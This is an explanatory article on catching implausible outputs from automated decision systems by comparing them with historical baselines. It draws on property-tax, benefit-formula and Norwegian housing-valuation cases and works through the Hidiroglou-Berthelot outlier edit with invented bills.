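# Using historical baselines to catch implausible outputs from automated decision systems

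## What a check against past records is

Tax agencies, benefit offices and billing departments use software to set amounts and decide entitlements, often with little or no human work on each case. Such software is an automated decision system, whether it applies fixed rules or a model learned from data. Its output is the amount, valuation, bill or decision it produces for one case. One safeguard is to compare each output with earlier records and have a person review any large difference before the decision takes effect. The comparison does not require knowing how the software produced the output, so it works on both a forty-year-old billing program and a machine-learned model.

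### The $400 million house in Porter County

Until about October 2004, a house in Valparaiso, Indiana, had a taxable value of $121,900 and a yearly property tax bill of about $1,500. Then its value in Porter County's computer became $400 million, and the next bill was $8 million, as the Associated Press reported in *There goes the neighborhood* (2006). The Indiana State Board of Accounts' *Audit Report of County Auditor, Porter County, Indiana* attributes the change to a programming error that let an outside user of the system accidentally overwrite the figure.

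The county treasurer's office noticed the bill, so the bill itself did little harm. The harm came through the tax rate, which local officials set by dividing the money they need by the value of all the taxable property in the district. *How Property Taxes (Don't) Work* (2006), a post on the blog Talking Tax Policy, explains the consequence with round numbers. A town with $1 billion of property that needs $10 million sets a rate of 1 percent. If $400 million of that property does not exist, the same rate brings in only $6 million.

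Porter County had by then advanced tax money to its local bodies on the strength of the inflated total. In February 2006 it asked 18 of them to return about $3.1 million, of which the city of Valparaiso and its school system owed $2.7 million. (Wasatch County, Utah, later repeated the accident with a home valued at $1 billion, which left a school district about $4.4 million short, as KPCW reported in *Wasatch School District Focuses on $4.4 Million Shortfall Caused by Tax Error* (2019).)

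A comparison with the previous year would have exposed the Valparaiso figure, which was about 3,280 times the old value. The check would not have needed statistics or a carefully chosen cut-off. A rule that blocked any valuation that had at least doubled would have caught the error, and so would a rule that blocked only increases of a hundredfold or more.

But a county employee spotted the problem the day after it arose, and in May 2005 the bank that held the homeowner's escrow account received the tax bill and reported the error again, according to Inman, a real estate news service that drew on the Chicago Tribune's reporting. The director of the county's information technology department told the Associated Press that her staff had told the county auditor's office, which keeps the tax records, how to correct the value. The $400 million still stayed in the documents officials used to calculate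 tax rates. "It didn't get fixed all the way," the treasurer said. The State Board of Accounts also found that the auditor's office received a daily report detailing all changes to assessed values.

So the county had early access to the information it needed, but it had no procedure for using that information to trigger a stop.

### The four parts of the check

A check against past records has four parts. The historical baseline is the earlier record, or a forecast made from earlier records, with which the agency compares the new output. For the Valparaiso house, the obvious baseline was the previous year's figure of $121,900. The deviation is the distance between the output and its baseline, which an agency can express in dollars, as a ratio or in other ways. The threshold is the size of deviation above which the agency flags a case. The action is to send the flagged case to a human reviewer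 and hold the output, which may still be correct, until the reviewer has decided.

Porter County's daily report supplied the information needed for the first two parts. It had no threshold because it covered every change, so a new garage and a $400 million bungalow would each get one entry. Nothing in the state's account suggests that a large change caused later documents to be held. The employee who noticed the error had to rely on people in other offices to act on it, and some of them did not.

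Financial auditors run a procedure with the same four parts. They form an expectation for a figure in a company's accounts, such as the year's interest expense, and measure how far the recorded amount differs from it. They also set a threshold for differences and investigate any that exceed it. CPA Practice Advisor reported in *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures* that Erica Williams, then chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, said the board had found auditors through its oversight work who never set this threshold.

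The regulator also worried about the baseline. A rule it proposed in June 2024 and summarised in *Substantive Analytical Procedures* would bar auditors from basing their expectation on the figure they are examining, a mistake known as circular auditing. Property tax offices can make the same mistake. If someone in Porter County had compared the budget documents with the current tax roll, the two would have matched, because both contained the $400 million.

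Neighbouring LaPorte County had a manual version of the whole procedure. Its software generated assessments from what township assessors entered about each property, and the county then prepared a "roll book" of owners and assessed values. Before finalising the book, the county auditor compared it with the prior year's data to find "large or unusual changes" and asked the county assessor whether anyone had entered an item wrongly or left one out, according to the Indiana State Board of Accounts' *Audit Report of County Assessor, LaPorte County, Indiana* (2008). The report gives no number for "large", so the auditor seems to have relied on judgment.

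### Between calculation and effect

LaPorte's comparison comes after the software has calculated the values and before anyone uses them. The check belongs there because earlier there is no output to test, and later the agency would have to correct a decision that somebody had already received, or had paid or budgeted on the basis of.

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, uses a modern version of the same sequence. The county assessor's office uses a machine-learned model to estimate what each of more than one million residential properties would sell for. Its technical documentation, *model-res-avm*, describes separate stages for training the model, estimating values and measuring accuracy. Once the office has selected a final model, a last stage exports the values to spreadsheets for "desk review". Analysts review and adjust the values before the office mails notices to homeowners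 (Cook County Assessor's Office, *How Assessments Work in Cook County*, 2022).

Under the office's written procedure, *Desk Review*, analysts check how much a property's value has changed since the year before, how the model's estimate compares with the latest sale price, and whether similar homes nearby have similar values. If a property looks unusual on any of these checks, the analyst reads the deed to see whether the last sale was a genuine market sale, compares the recorded size and construction with aerial and public images, and searches the office's older files for data entry errors. The deeds and images are corroborating records, meaning separate records that can support or contradict an output.

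This procedure leaves the threshold to the analyst's judgement, which makes the check flexible but also makes it hard for an outsider to know what it would catch. It also separates the reasons for reviewing a value from the reasons for changing it. An analyst may change a value if the property's recorded characteristics do not match the images, if the senior data scientist concludes that the software erred, or if a senior official authorises it. The Cook County Assessor's Office specifies that an odd ratio of estimate to sale price is not enough by itself, and a large change since last year is not on the list of sufficient reasons either. Whoever changes a value must also record a comment.

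The Porter County case complicates the idea of a single gap because the wrong value took effect in both the homeowner's bill and the tax rates. The correction reached only the bill. A hold protects an agency only if it comes before every use of the output.

### Implausible and wrong

An output is implausible when it is far from what past records would suggest, and wrong when it differs from what the law and the facts of the case require. The agency runs the check to find wrong outputs, but the check measures only implausibility. An output can be implausible, wrong, both, or neither. The table gives a real case of each and shows how a check with a sensible threshold would have treated it.

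| | Correct output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| **Large change, flagged** | Over $1,000 more a month for some Social Security recipients after a change in the law: false alarm | House worth $121,900 valued at $400 million: error caught |
| **Small change, not flagged** | Social Security increase of 3.6 percent for 2027: rightly passed | Social Security increase of 2.4 percent in December 1999, which should have been 2.5 percent: missed error |

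The Social Security Fairness Act, a US law of 2025, led to large but correct changes in benefit payments. It abolished two rules that had reduced benefits for people who also drew certain pensions, mostly from public employment. Some recipients' monthly payments hardly changed, while others became eligible for over $1,000 more each month, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Fairness Act*. The agency paid some of the increases through automated runs. Compared with the previous month's payment, the largest increases would look like a malfunction, even though Congress had ordered them. If a check flags an output that turns out to be correct, the flag is a false alarm.

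Most outputs differ little from past records and are correct. A typical example is the yearly cost-of-living adjustment, which raises Social Security benefits in line with consumer prices. The 2027 adjustment is 3.6 percent, or $75 a month for the average retirement benefit, according to *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026).

The cost-of-living adjustment of December 1999 looked just as harmless. A software error at the Bureau of Labor Statistics had distorted the consumer price index, so recipients got an increase of 2.4 percent instead of 2.5 percent, a *difference* of one dollar a month on a monthly benefit of $1,000. The bureau announced the mistake in September 2000. After Congress passed special legislation, the Social Security Administration raised the affected benefits in July 2001 and made a one-time payment for the 19 months of shortfall, according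 to its manual entry *July 2001 COLA* (2004).

No check against past adjustments could have caught the incorrect figure of 2.4 percent. It would have been a missed error, which is a wrong output that passes without a flag. The agency's table in *Automatic Determinations* gives the three previous increases as 2.9, 2.1 and 1.3 percent, and 2.4 percent is within that range. The correct figure, 2.5 percent, was slightly further from the previous year's 1.3 percent, so with that year as the baseline, any threshold low enough to flag the incorrect figure would have flagged the correct one as well.

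An output can also be suspicious because it doesn't change. In LaPorte County, state auditors questioned a parcel of land that was valued at $500 in 2002, 2005 and 2006. The software had generated a value of $5,600, but someone voided that figure, and an adjustment returned the value to $500. The State Board of Accounts reported that the parcel belonged to the county assessor, who had changed the value herself. A comparison with the previous year would have flagged the software's $5,600, an elevenfold increase, but not the $500.

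### Precision, recall and base rate

Each cell of the table can hold a count of many cases, and three ratios of these counts describe how well a check performs. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong before any check.

A hypothetical office issues 10,000 bills, of which 100 are wrong. Its check flags 200 bills, and reviewers find that 60 of those are wrong.

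- The base rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1 percent.
- Precision is 60 out of 200, or 30 percent, and the other 140 flags are false alarms.
- Recall is 60 out of 100, or 60 percent, and the other 40 wrong bills are missed errors.

The top row of the table determines precision, and the right-hand column determines recall, so a check can score high on one and low on the other. A check that flags only thousandfold increases will almost never raise a false alarm, but it will miss nearly every error. Flagging every bill gives perfect recall and a precision equal to the base rate, so it does nothing to separate wrong bills from correct ones. Between these extremes, precision depends heavily on the base rate, because when errors are rare even a good check produces many false alarms.

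Precision is also easier for an agency to measure than recall. Reviewers see every flagged case, so the agency can calculate precision from their ordinary work, provided that they judge correctly and record what they found. Recall depends on the unflagged cases, which nobody normally reviews.

### Other safeguards that resemble it

Input validation checks data before the system uses it in any calculation, usually against fixed limits. A limit of $50 million per house would have stopped the Porter County entry, but it would have allowed an entry of $1,219,000, which is a possible price for a house even though it is ten times what this one was worth.

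A check against past records tests the agency's own figure, whereas fraud scoring rates claimants by how likely they are to be cheating. A large deviation from past records may have nothing to do with the person's conduct. The homeowner in Valparaiso, for example, played no part in the error in the county's computer.

In a random audit, the agency picks cases at random and examines them even if they look ordinary. This finds rare errors slowly, but it includes unflagged cases, so the agency can estimate recall.

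Monitoring for model drift tracks whether a model's accuracy over many cases declines as conditions change. Cook County runs a related check by comparing its model's predictions with sales it kept out of the training data. The predictions can be accurate on average even if the value for one house is badly wrong.

A person can appeal a decision only after receiving it, and has to notice the error and contest it in time. The Cook County Assessor's Office mailed notices to homeowners in New Trier Township on July 19, 2022, and they had until August 19 to appeal. Most appeals also contest valuations that are too high, since owners have little reason to appeal when the county has undervalued their house.

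## Which record to compare the new output with

Almost any earlier record would have exposed the error in the $400 million house valuation, because it multiplied the house's value by thousands. The choice of baseline matters when the change is smaller. In February 2016 Arkansas's human services department reassessed Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy. The state pays his parents to care for him at home. The new assessment lowered his entitlement from 56 hours of care a week to 32, as Davis reported in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. His condition had not changed, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020).

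His new award of 32 hours was 43 percent lower than his last one. But it was the same as everyone else's in the group to which the state's formula had assigned him, because all members of that group receive the same number of hours, according to *ARChoices*, a fact sheet by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented him in court.

An agency can compare an output with the case's last value, its longer history, similar cases, a forecast, a corroborating record, or a second output for the same case.

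### The case's own past

Comparing the new output with the last value assumes that the last value was right and that little has happened since. The comparison needs only one stored number per case and no statistics, and it exposes overwritten fields, misplaced decimal points and new formulas that change the results of people whose circumstances haven't changed. If the last value was wrong, the check can miss a repeated error, as with the LaPorte County parcel that stayed at $500, and flag the correction instead.

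A longer history also shows how much a case normally moves. Suppose two households each get a $300 electricity bill in January after paying $150 in December. One heats with electricity and has had the same jump every winter for five years, while the other has never had one. The two bills look the same when compared only with December's, but five years of bills show that the jump is normal for the first household and unusual for the second. Using a longer history assumes that the old pattern still holds, and the record may include years with different laws or prices. This method also doesn't work for new cases, which have no record.

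A long run of identical values can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Tammy Dobbs, another Arkansan with cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of care a week after moving to the state in 2008, and the formula cut her hours to 32 in 2016. Because 56 was the most her programme allowed, her record would be the same whether she needed 56 hours or 80, even though eight years at that level make the cut look more suspicious than one year would. Repeated assessments also don't confirm one another if each assessor starts from the previous figure.

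### Similar cases and forecasts

Comparing a case with similar cases can expose a value that has been wrong for years, which the case's own history cannot do. The comparison assumes that the cases are alike in whatever determines the output, so its usefulness depends largely on which cases the agency groups together.

Norway's home valuations show the difficulty. The tax authority takes home values from a model that Statistics Norway builds from sales of other homes. From 2010 the model divided the country into about 260 price areas, one of which was the whole municipality of Bærum, next to Oslo. The updated model for 2026 has about 1,200 areas and draws on nearly 900,000 sales over ten years, according to the finance minister's slide presentation *Mer rettferdig formuesskatt med oppdatert boligmodell* (Stoltenberg, 2026). Homes in a smaller area are more alike, but there are fewer of them.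 Spread evenly, 900,000 sales would give each of 260 areas about 3,500 sales and each of 1,200 areas only 750, or 75 a year, so one unusual sale would affect the estimates more.

A comparison with similar cases also fails when the same fault affects the whole group. In Arkansas, faulty coding of cerebral palsy led to wrong calculations for hundreds of people. Comparing one person's new award with the others' new awards would have shown nothing strange. The group's awards from before the new software would have been a better baseline.

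An agency can compare new output with a forecast if it knows how the value should move. The Norwegian Tax Administration expects home prices to rise by an average of 9.8 percent between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026, according to *The taxable value of your residential property in your tax deduction card*. A home worth 5 million Norwegian kroner at the end of 2024 should then be worth about 5.49 million at the end of 2026. If the system still valued it at exactly 5 million, a check against the forecast could flag the output, but a check against the last value would pass it.

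But some towns grow faster or slower than average, and forecasts become less accurate over time. Idaho used a tool to set care budgets for disabled people, and knew that it had to recalibrate the tool every year to keep up with costs. Brown and colleagues report that it failed to do so, and a judge found that the state had built the tool on a small, unrepresentative set of data. Idaho's tool set the budgets themselves, but a forecast used as a baseline becomes outdated in the same way.

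### Records from outside the calculation

Unlike a past value, a corroborating record can help decide which of two figures is right. In Britain, for instance, officials can compare the income on a benefit claim with the payroll figures that employers send to the tax authority. Using a second record this way assumes that it is independent of the first, describes the same thing and period, and is more reliable.

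Norwegian homeowners can supply such a record themselves. An owner who thinks the model's value is too high can enter a lower one and support it with evidence such as an appraisal. Hardly anyone has a reason to prove that their home is worth more than the tax authority thinks, so this route rarely corrects undervaluation.

For care hours, the right record may not exist. A doctor's notes can confirm that Ledgerwood still has cerebral palsy, but they do not contain a correct number of hours. Osman, Paul and Weil explain in *Calculated Need* that each US state designs its own rules for who gets home care, and how much, under Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes.

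The remaining baseline is a second output for the same case, which requires no historical data. It assumes only that the two outputs should match or have a fixed relationship. In Denmark, for example, a plot of land should not be valued higher than the whole property that includes it. Two programs that apply the same rules to the same answers should also produce the same award. A mismatch means there is a fault even when both figures look ordinary. However, it doesn't show which figure is wrong, and the comparison misses errors caused by a bad input that both calculations share.

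### The argument for relying on history

The case for comparing new outputs with old ones has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Past outputs were mostly right.
2. The circumstances that determine an output change slowly.
3. So a correct new output will usually be close to the old one, and a large change is more likely to be an error than a small change is.

The conclusion also assumes that errors often change an output by a large amount. The error in the Social Security increase was small, making it 2.4 percent instead of 2.5 percent.

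As a hypothetical example, an office produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Half of the wrong outputs and 1 percent of the correct ones show a large change. That makes 149 large changes, 50 wrong and 99 correct, so about 34 percent of the large changes are errors. The other 50 errors are among the 9,851 small changes, an error rate of about 0.5 percent. A large change is therefore about 66 times as likely to be an error as a small one, although most large changes are still correct.

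Now suppose that a new law causes a large change in 20 percent of the correct outputs. The 50 wrong outputs would then make up about 2.5 percent of the 2,030 large changes. A large change would still be about four times as likely to be wrong as a small one, but roughly 39 of every 40 flags would be false alarms. This happens because the second premise no longer holds for a fifth of the cases, even though the errors and the check are the same as before.

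That premise is more plausible for people and buildings than for the rules and prices that also affect an output. Cerebral palsy is lifelong, and few houses double in size within a year, but a legislature can change the rules for everyone on a single day. An agency that knows about a new rule can include it in a forecast. If it compares new outputs with last year's figures instead, it will flag thousands of cases just because the rule changed.

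The first premise has a different weakness, because "mostly right" describes an average and the check depends on where the old errors were. If they were few and scattered, correcting them will seldom add many flags. But if they were concentrated in one kind of case and the agency then repairs its method, the largest changes may be corrections. A large change could even be evidence that the new output is right, if corrections produce more large changes than the remaining errors do.

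### Norway's new housing values

Norway taxes net wealth and counts only part of a main home's market value. Under the original rules for 2026, the taxable share was 25 percent of the value up to NOK 10 million and 70 percent of anything above that. In 2021, parliament asked the government to bring valuations of expensive homes closer to market value. The old valuation model was especially inaccurate for the most expensive and cheapest homes, according to a letter from the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, attached to Stortinget's *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om Representantforslag fra stortingsrepresentantene Henrik Asheim og Ola Svenneby* (2026), a report by parliament's finance committee.

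One purpose of the reform was therefore to produce large increases for expensive homes. Checking against the previous year's values would have put many of these intended corrections at the top of the reviewers' list. Many other homes fell in value.

The tax rules also made some taxable values change by a larger percentage than the model's estimates. If a home's estimated value rose from NOK 10 million to 14 million, an increase of 40 percent, its taxable value rose from NOK 2.5 million to 5.3 million, or 112 percent. A reviewer who compared only taxable values would have mistaken the jump for a model error, although much of it came from the 70 percent band.

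The government expected the new home values to bring in about NOK 435 million, and it raised the tax-free allowance from NOK 1.76 million to NOK 1.9 million so that total revenue would not rise. In January 2026 Statistics Norway entered the new values into its tax model and found that revenue would be about NOK 550 million above the budget estimate. According to Stoltenberg's presentation, homes with higher values added NOK 1,560 million to revenue, and homes with lower values reduced it by NOK 580 million.

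Opposition members of the finance committee objected that the government had underestimated the effect on many homeowners because the original calculations used older data. If they were right, the overshoot was a forecasting error and did not show that the model had overvalued any particular home. The Progress Party still wanted to suspend the model while experts examined it, but no other party on the committee joined that proposal. Stortinget records that the committee recommended rejecting the Liberals' motion to apply the 2025 version for the whole 2026 tax year.

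In its revised budget, the government kept the model but raised the limit for the 25 percent rate from NOK 10 million to 14 million, starting with the 2026 tax year. This change alone would cost about NOK 830 million, according to Stortinget's *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om Endringar i skatte- og avgiftslovgivinga* (2026), the committee's report on the proposal. Combined with the unexpected NOK 550 million, the change left the state about NOK 280 million worse off than if it had not changed the wealth tax at all. A committee majority backed the new limit, while the Conservatives and the Liberals wanted NOK 20 million and the Progress Party wanted to abolish the higher band. The government also let owners use an appraisal from any time in the tax year as evidence.

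The finance ministry (Finansdepartementet) estimates that all the year's changes to the wealth tax together would mean about 459,000 people pay less and 196,000 pay more, in its answer *Svar på spørsmål til skriftlig besvarelse nr. 1769 fra stortingsrepresentant Marthe Hammer* (2026). The estimate leaves out owners who will document a lower value, so the final numbers may differ.

The ministry that adopted the new values claims they are more accurate. This is plausible, since a villa by the fjord and a terraced house inland no longer have to be in the same price area. The claim can be tested against actual sale prices, home by home, but not against the previous year's tax values, because the dispute is about whether those were right.

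### The Arkansas care hours

Norway's old values had a known bias. In Arkansas the two sides disagreed about whether the old figures were any good.

Before 2016, a nurse visited each person, asked about their needs and set their weekly hours. From 2013, the nurse used a questionnaire of more than 280 questions but still decided the hours. In January 2016, the state merged two care programmes into one, called ARChoices, and replaced the nurses' decisions with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. The formula sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with fixed hours.

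Ethel Jacobs, a woman with Alzheimer's disease, went from 46 hours a week to 35. According to Davis (2018), in *Judge*, a review in May 2016 found that hours had fallen for 47 percent of the people assessed, risen for 43 percent and stayed the same for 10 percent. The state did not publish the size of these changes. About 100 people went to Legal Aid of Arkansas within a year. Most had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost between 20 and 60 percent of them. People seek a lawyer when they lose hours, so this group is weak evidence of the average change.

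State officials defended the formula by attacking the baseline. They said the nurses' awards had been open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that the formula was more objective. The Arkansas Department of Human Services said the federal government had approved the merged programme on the understanding that the state would use "an objective tool" to set hours. When Legal Aid proposed returning to nurses' judgement in 2018, a federal Medicaid official replied that his agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

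If nurses had given similar people very different hours, the first premise is false, and Ledgerwood's 56 hours are no more trustworthy than the 32. But recipients pointed out that the state had produced little evidence of such bias. The state could have looked for it by having two nurses assess the same people separately. The fact that 43 percent of people had their hours increased doesn't show whether the nurses were inconsistent, because erratic old awards and an erratic new formula would each lead to some increases and some cuts.

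For some people, a one-point difference on a few questions changed the formula's award by dozens of hours a month. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the cases, said that people whose condition had not changed got wildly different scores from one assessment to the next. Brant Fries, a health researcher who helped develop the system, said studies suggested that this rarely happens.

Policy caused part of the fall in hours. As of November 2016, one person had qualified for 81 hours and 158 people for 46, while everyone else assessed had 37 or fewer. Judging by these awards, someone who used to get 56 hours would lose at least 10 even if the software worked perfectly, unless they met the special criteria for the 81-hour group, such as dependence on a breathing machine.

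Another part was error, which a second calculation revealed. At a federal trial in October 2016, De Liban asked Fries to use Jacobs's assessment to assign her to a group. Fries's result differed from the software's. A lawyer for the state then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and said the state would restore Jacobs's hours. The vendor had installed a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes problems. Fries later found that this had hurt about 19 percent of all beneficiaries.

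Even then, the parties disagreed about what counted as an "error". New York used the same version, and Fries called the choice between the two marginal, with the other version "slightly better" for Arkansas. The cerebral palsy fault was clearer, since the vendor's president conceded that it was his company's mistake. The fault had mostly lowered people's hours.

A check against previous awards would have flagged Ledgerwood and Jacobs, and reviewers who investigated the flags might have found the faults before they came out at trial. But reviewers could not have worked out from the size of a cut how much of it came from the new hours, the version of the formula or the coding.

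The courts did not settle which number was right either. In July 2016 the federal judge ordered the state not to reduce Jacobs's benefits during the case but declined to stop it from using the assessment tool, according to Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), a court docket. After the trial, Jacobs won because the state had not adequately explained the cut to her. She lost her claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). Ledgerwood had already won an administrative appeal, also because of the poor explanation.

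Ledgerwood and six others then sued in state court over how the state had adopted the formula. They alleged that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent. The state supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting them, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the state had not given the public adequate notice, and barred it from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule. The state tried an emergency rule, but Griffen suspended it and held the Department of Human Services in contempt. He lifted the ban that October, after the state held public hearings and adopted a permanent rule. The supreme court overturned the contempt finding five to two in April 2019, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

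By then the state had switched to a different method, in use since January 2019. The disputes continued, and in 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a suit over reduced and terminated services, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

### Separating a new method from a new error

If a new output differs from the recorded value, the circumstances changed, the rules or the method changed, or at least one of the two values is wrong. An agency can't tell which explanation is correct from the difference alone, such as the 24 between 56 and 32, so it can't rule out an error in the old value.

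An agency that changes its method can narrow the choice by running the old data through the new method. The Norwegian Tax Administration already does the necessary calculation. It works out what each home would have been worth in 2024 under the updated model and then adds expected price growth. This makes it possible to split the total change in two:

new output ÷ old output = (old data under the new method ÷ old output) × (new output ÷ old data under the new method)

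Suppose the old model valued a home at NOK 10 million for 2024, and the updated model values it at NOK 12 million for the same year. Price growth of 9.8 percent then brings the new figure to about NOK 13.2 million. The total rise is 32 percent, with a factor of 1.2 from the change of model and 1.098 from prices. If the new figure were NOK 132 million, the first factor would still be 1.2, but the second would be about 11, which no forecast of house prices explains. The second factor is therefore better for catching slips in single cases. The first combines the new model's corrections with its mistakes, and the agency needs sale prices to tell them apart.

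Arkansas could have done something similar. Its nurses had used the long questionnaire since 2013, so the state already had many people's answers when it switched to the formula. Running the formula on those answers would have shown who would lose hours, and how many, before anyone lost them. It would not have isolated the cerebral palsy fault, which would have affected the results from old and new answers alike. Finding that fault took an independent calculation like the one Fries made in court.

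Even correct software would not have settled how much care Ledgerwood needs. Legal Aid advised clients whose families were covering the lost hours to log each task and how long it took. Whoever keeps such a log has a stake in the result, but the log records the care actually given, which neither award does.

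## How to measure a deviation

Once an agency has chosen a baseline, it has to express the gap between the baseline and the new output as a number. Suppose one household's electricity bill goes from $20 in March to $60 in April, and another's goes from $1,000 to $1,100. The second bill rose by more dollars, $100 against $40, but the first tripled while the second grew by 10 percent. An agency that flags every change of more than $50 will review only the $1,100 bill, while one that flags every bill that has more than doubled will review only the $60 bill.

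A fixed dollar limit fills the reviewers' list with large customers, whose bills move by hundreds of dollars in an ordinary month, yet it misses a $20 bill that rises to $69. A fixed ratio flags small bills too easily, since a flat that stood empty in March can triple its bill with $40 of electricity. Combining the two limits doesn't separate these two small bills, because a rule that requires a bill to exceed both limits misses them both, and a rule that requires only one flags them both.

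Percentage changes are also larger for rises than for equivalent falls. A bill that goes from $100 to $500 has risen by 400 percent, but one that goes from $500 to $100 has fallen by only 80 percent. A rule that flags changes of more than 100 percent will flag a fall only if the bill turns into a credit. Using the logarithm of the ratio of the new bill to the old one removes this problem. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61 and that of one fifth is −1.61, so a fivefold rise and a fivefold fall are equally far from zero.

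### Zeros, credits and missing bills

Ratios only make sense if both amounts are positive. If March's bill was zero, the ratio is undefined. Credits are worse, because the division works but the result is misleading. A household whose credit grows from $50 to $100 gets a ratio of 2, the same as a household whose bill doubles. Software that fills blanks with zeros also makes a new customer, who has no March bill, look the same as the owner of an empty house, whose bill may really be zero.

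Survey software usually leaves out records with zero or negative values. By default, the outlier routine in Statistics Canada's Banff data-checking software rejects negative values, and also rejects zeros when it compares current values with historical ones (see its manual page, *Outlier Detection*). This is often acceptable for a statistical office, which mainly wants a good total. But in a billing office, the excluded records include the household that owed nothing in March and received a $9,000 bill in April. The office can test those bills by their dollar difference or against similar households, and it needs at least a list of them. The R function that D'Orazio documents in *Hidiroglou-Berthelot procedure for detecting outliers with periodic data* returns the excluded records alongside the outliers.

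### Last month or the same month last year

An air-conditioned house might have a bill of $90 in June and $180 in July, after a bill of $175 the previous July. The new bill is double June's but only 3 percent above last July's. Comparing the same month in different years removes the seasonal effect, but it relies on an older baseline. If a meter fault doubles every bill from September onwards, the ratio will look normal again by the following September, because the baseline will be doubled too.

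An agency can also combine the two comparisons by dividing this year's June-to-July change by last year's. If the bill was $87.50 last June, it doubled in both summers, and the result is 1.

Data from one earlier July isn't enough to tell whether a jump is seasonal or happened once by chance. *Implementing a Data Driven Model for Automated Dynamic Outlier Detection* (Velic, Frawley and Eian, 2026) reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics sets a minimum of 24 months of data for detecting a yearly pattern. Many benefit claims and tenancies don't last that long, so an agency reviewing them has to use the seasonal pattern from similar cases.

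### The Hidiroglou-Berthelot edit

Statistical offices have the same trouble with business surveys, in which a corner shop and a steelworks may answer the same questionnaire. In 1986 M. A. Hidiroglou and J.-M. Berthelot published a method that puts relative change and size into one score. Statisticians call a test of reported data an edit, so this is the Hidiroglou-Berthelot edit. It has five steps, given here in the form that D'Orazio uses:

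1. Divide each current value by the previous one to get the ratio r.
2. Find the median of all the ratios, r_M, and measure how far each ratio is from it. If r is at least r_M, the distance is s = r/r_M − 1. If r is smaller, it is s = 1 − r_M/r. A bill with twice the median ratio gets +1 and a bill with half of it gets −1.
3. Weight the distance by size: E = s × (the larger of the two values)^U. The exponent U lies between 0 and 1. At 0 size has no influence, and at 1 it counts in full.
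4. Sort the scores and find their median, E_M, and their first and third quartiles, E_Q1 and E_Q3. The lower distance, d_1, is E_M − E_Q1, and the upper distance, d_3, is E_Q3 − E_M. If either is smaller than |A × E_M|, use that figure instead. A is normally 0.05.
5. Flag every score below E_M − C × d_1 or above E_M + C × d_3. A larger C means wider limits and fewer flags.

Common choices are 0.3 to 0.5 for U and 4 or 7 for C, although D'Orazio notes that a C of around 40 or higher can suit particular cases.

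The nine invented bills below come from a town where the heating season ends in April, so the typical bill falls by a fifth. Eight of the bills are correct. The other should have been $400, but the software dropped a zero and printed $40.

| March | April | Ratio r | Distance s (also E at U = 0) | E at U = 0.5 | E at U = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $40 (wrong) | 0.08 | −9.00 | −201.2 | −4,500 |
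| $180 | $90 | 0.50 | −0.60 | −8.0 | −108 |
| $150 | $100 | 0.67 | −0.20 | −2.4 | −30 |
| $120 | $90 | 0.75 | −0.07 | −0.7 | −8 |
| $100 | $80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $50 | $44 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 5 |
| $240 | $228 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 2.9 | 45 |
| $1,000 | $1,100 | 1.10 | 0.38 | 12.4 | 412.5 |
| $20 | $60 | 3.00 | 2.75 | 21.3 | 165 |

For the bill that tripled, the ratio is 3 and the median ratio is 0.8, so s = 3/0.8 − 1 = 2.75. With U at 0.5, the weight is the square root of 60, about 7.75, and the score is 21.3. The $1,100 bill rose by only 10 percent while the typical bill fell by 20 percent, so it is 37.5 percent higher than it would have been if it had followed the median.

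When the nine scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the third is the first quartile, the fifth is the median and the seventh is the third quartile. At U = 0.5 these are −2.45, 0 and 2.90. If C is 4, the limits are −9.8 and 11.6, and the check flags three bills: the wrong one, the $1,100 bill and the $60 bill. Changing U or C can change which bills are flagged.

| | C = 4 | C = 7 | C = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
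| **U = 0** | $40, $60 | $40, $60 | $40 |
| **U = 0.5** | $40, $60, $1,100 | $40, $60 | $40 |
| **U = 1** | $40, $1,100 | $40, $1,100 | $40 |

All nine settings catch the dropped zero. The exponent U mostly determines which correct bill a reviewer also has to check, the small one with the large relative change or the large one with the large dollar change. The large bill matters more to a statistical office because it has more effect on the total. A benefit office has less reason to prioritize it, since losing $100 may hurt a household on $200 a month more than one on $2,000. It might therefore choose a lower U than a statistical office would.

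C = 40 gives perfect results in this table only because the error was tenfold. If the software had halved the bill to $200 instead, the bill's score at U = 0.5 would have been −22.4. The limits for C = 7 would still have caught that error, but those for C = 40 would have missed it. No value of C is right in general, and Statistics Canada's software has no default. The choice depends on what reviews and missed errors cost, which the next section covers.

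Measuring from the median ratio keeps the check from flagging a whole town when bills change in spring. It would also hide a fault that cut everyone's bill by a fifth, since the median would fall too.

### When many bills change by the same factor

The minimum distance in the fourth step is meant to keep the limits from getting too close together when most scores are nearly equal. It has no effect in the example because the median score is 0, and A × 0 is 0. The median score is 0 whenever the number of bills is odd, because the middle bill has the median ratio, and it is normally close to 0 when the number is even.

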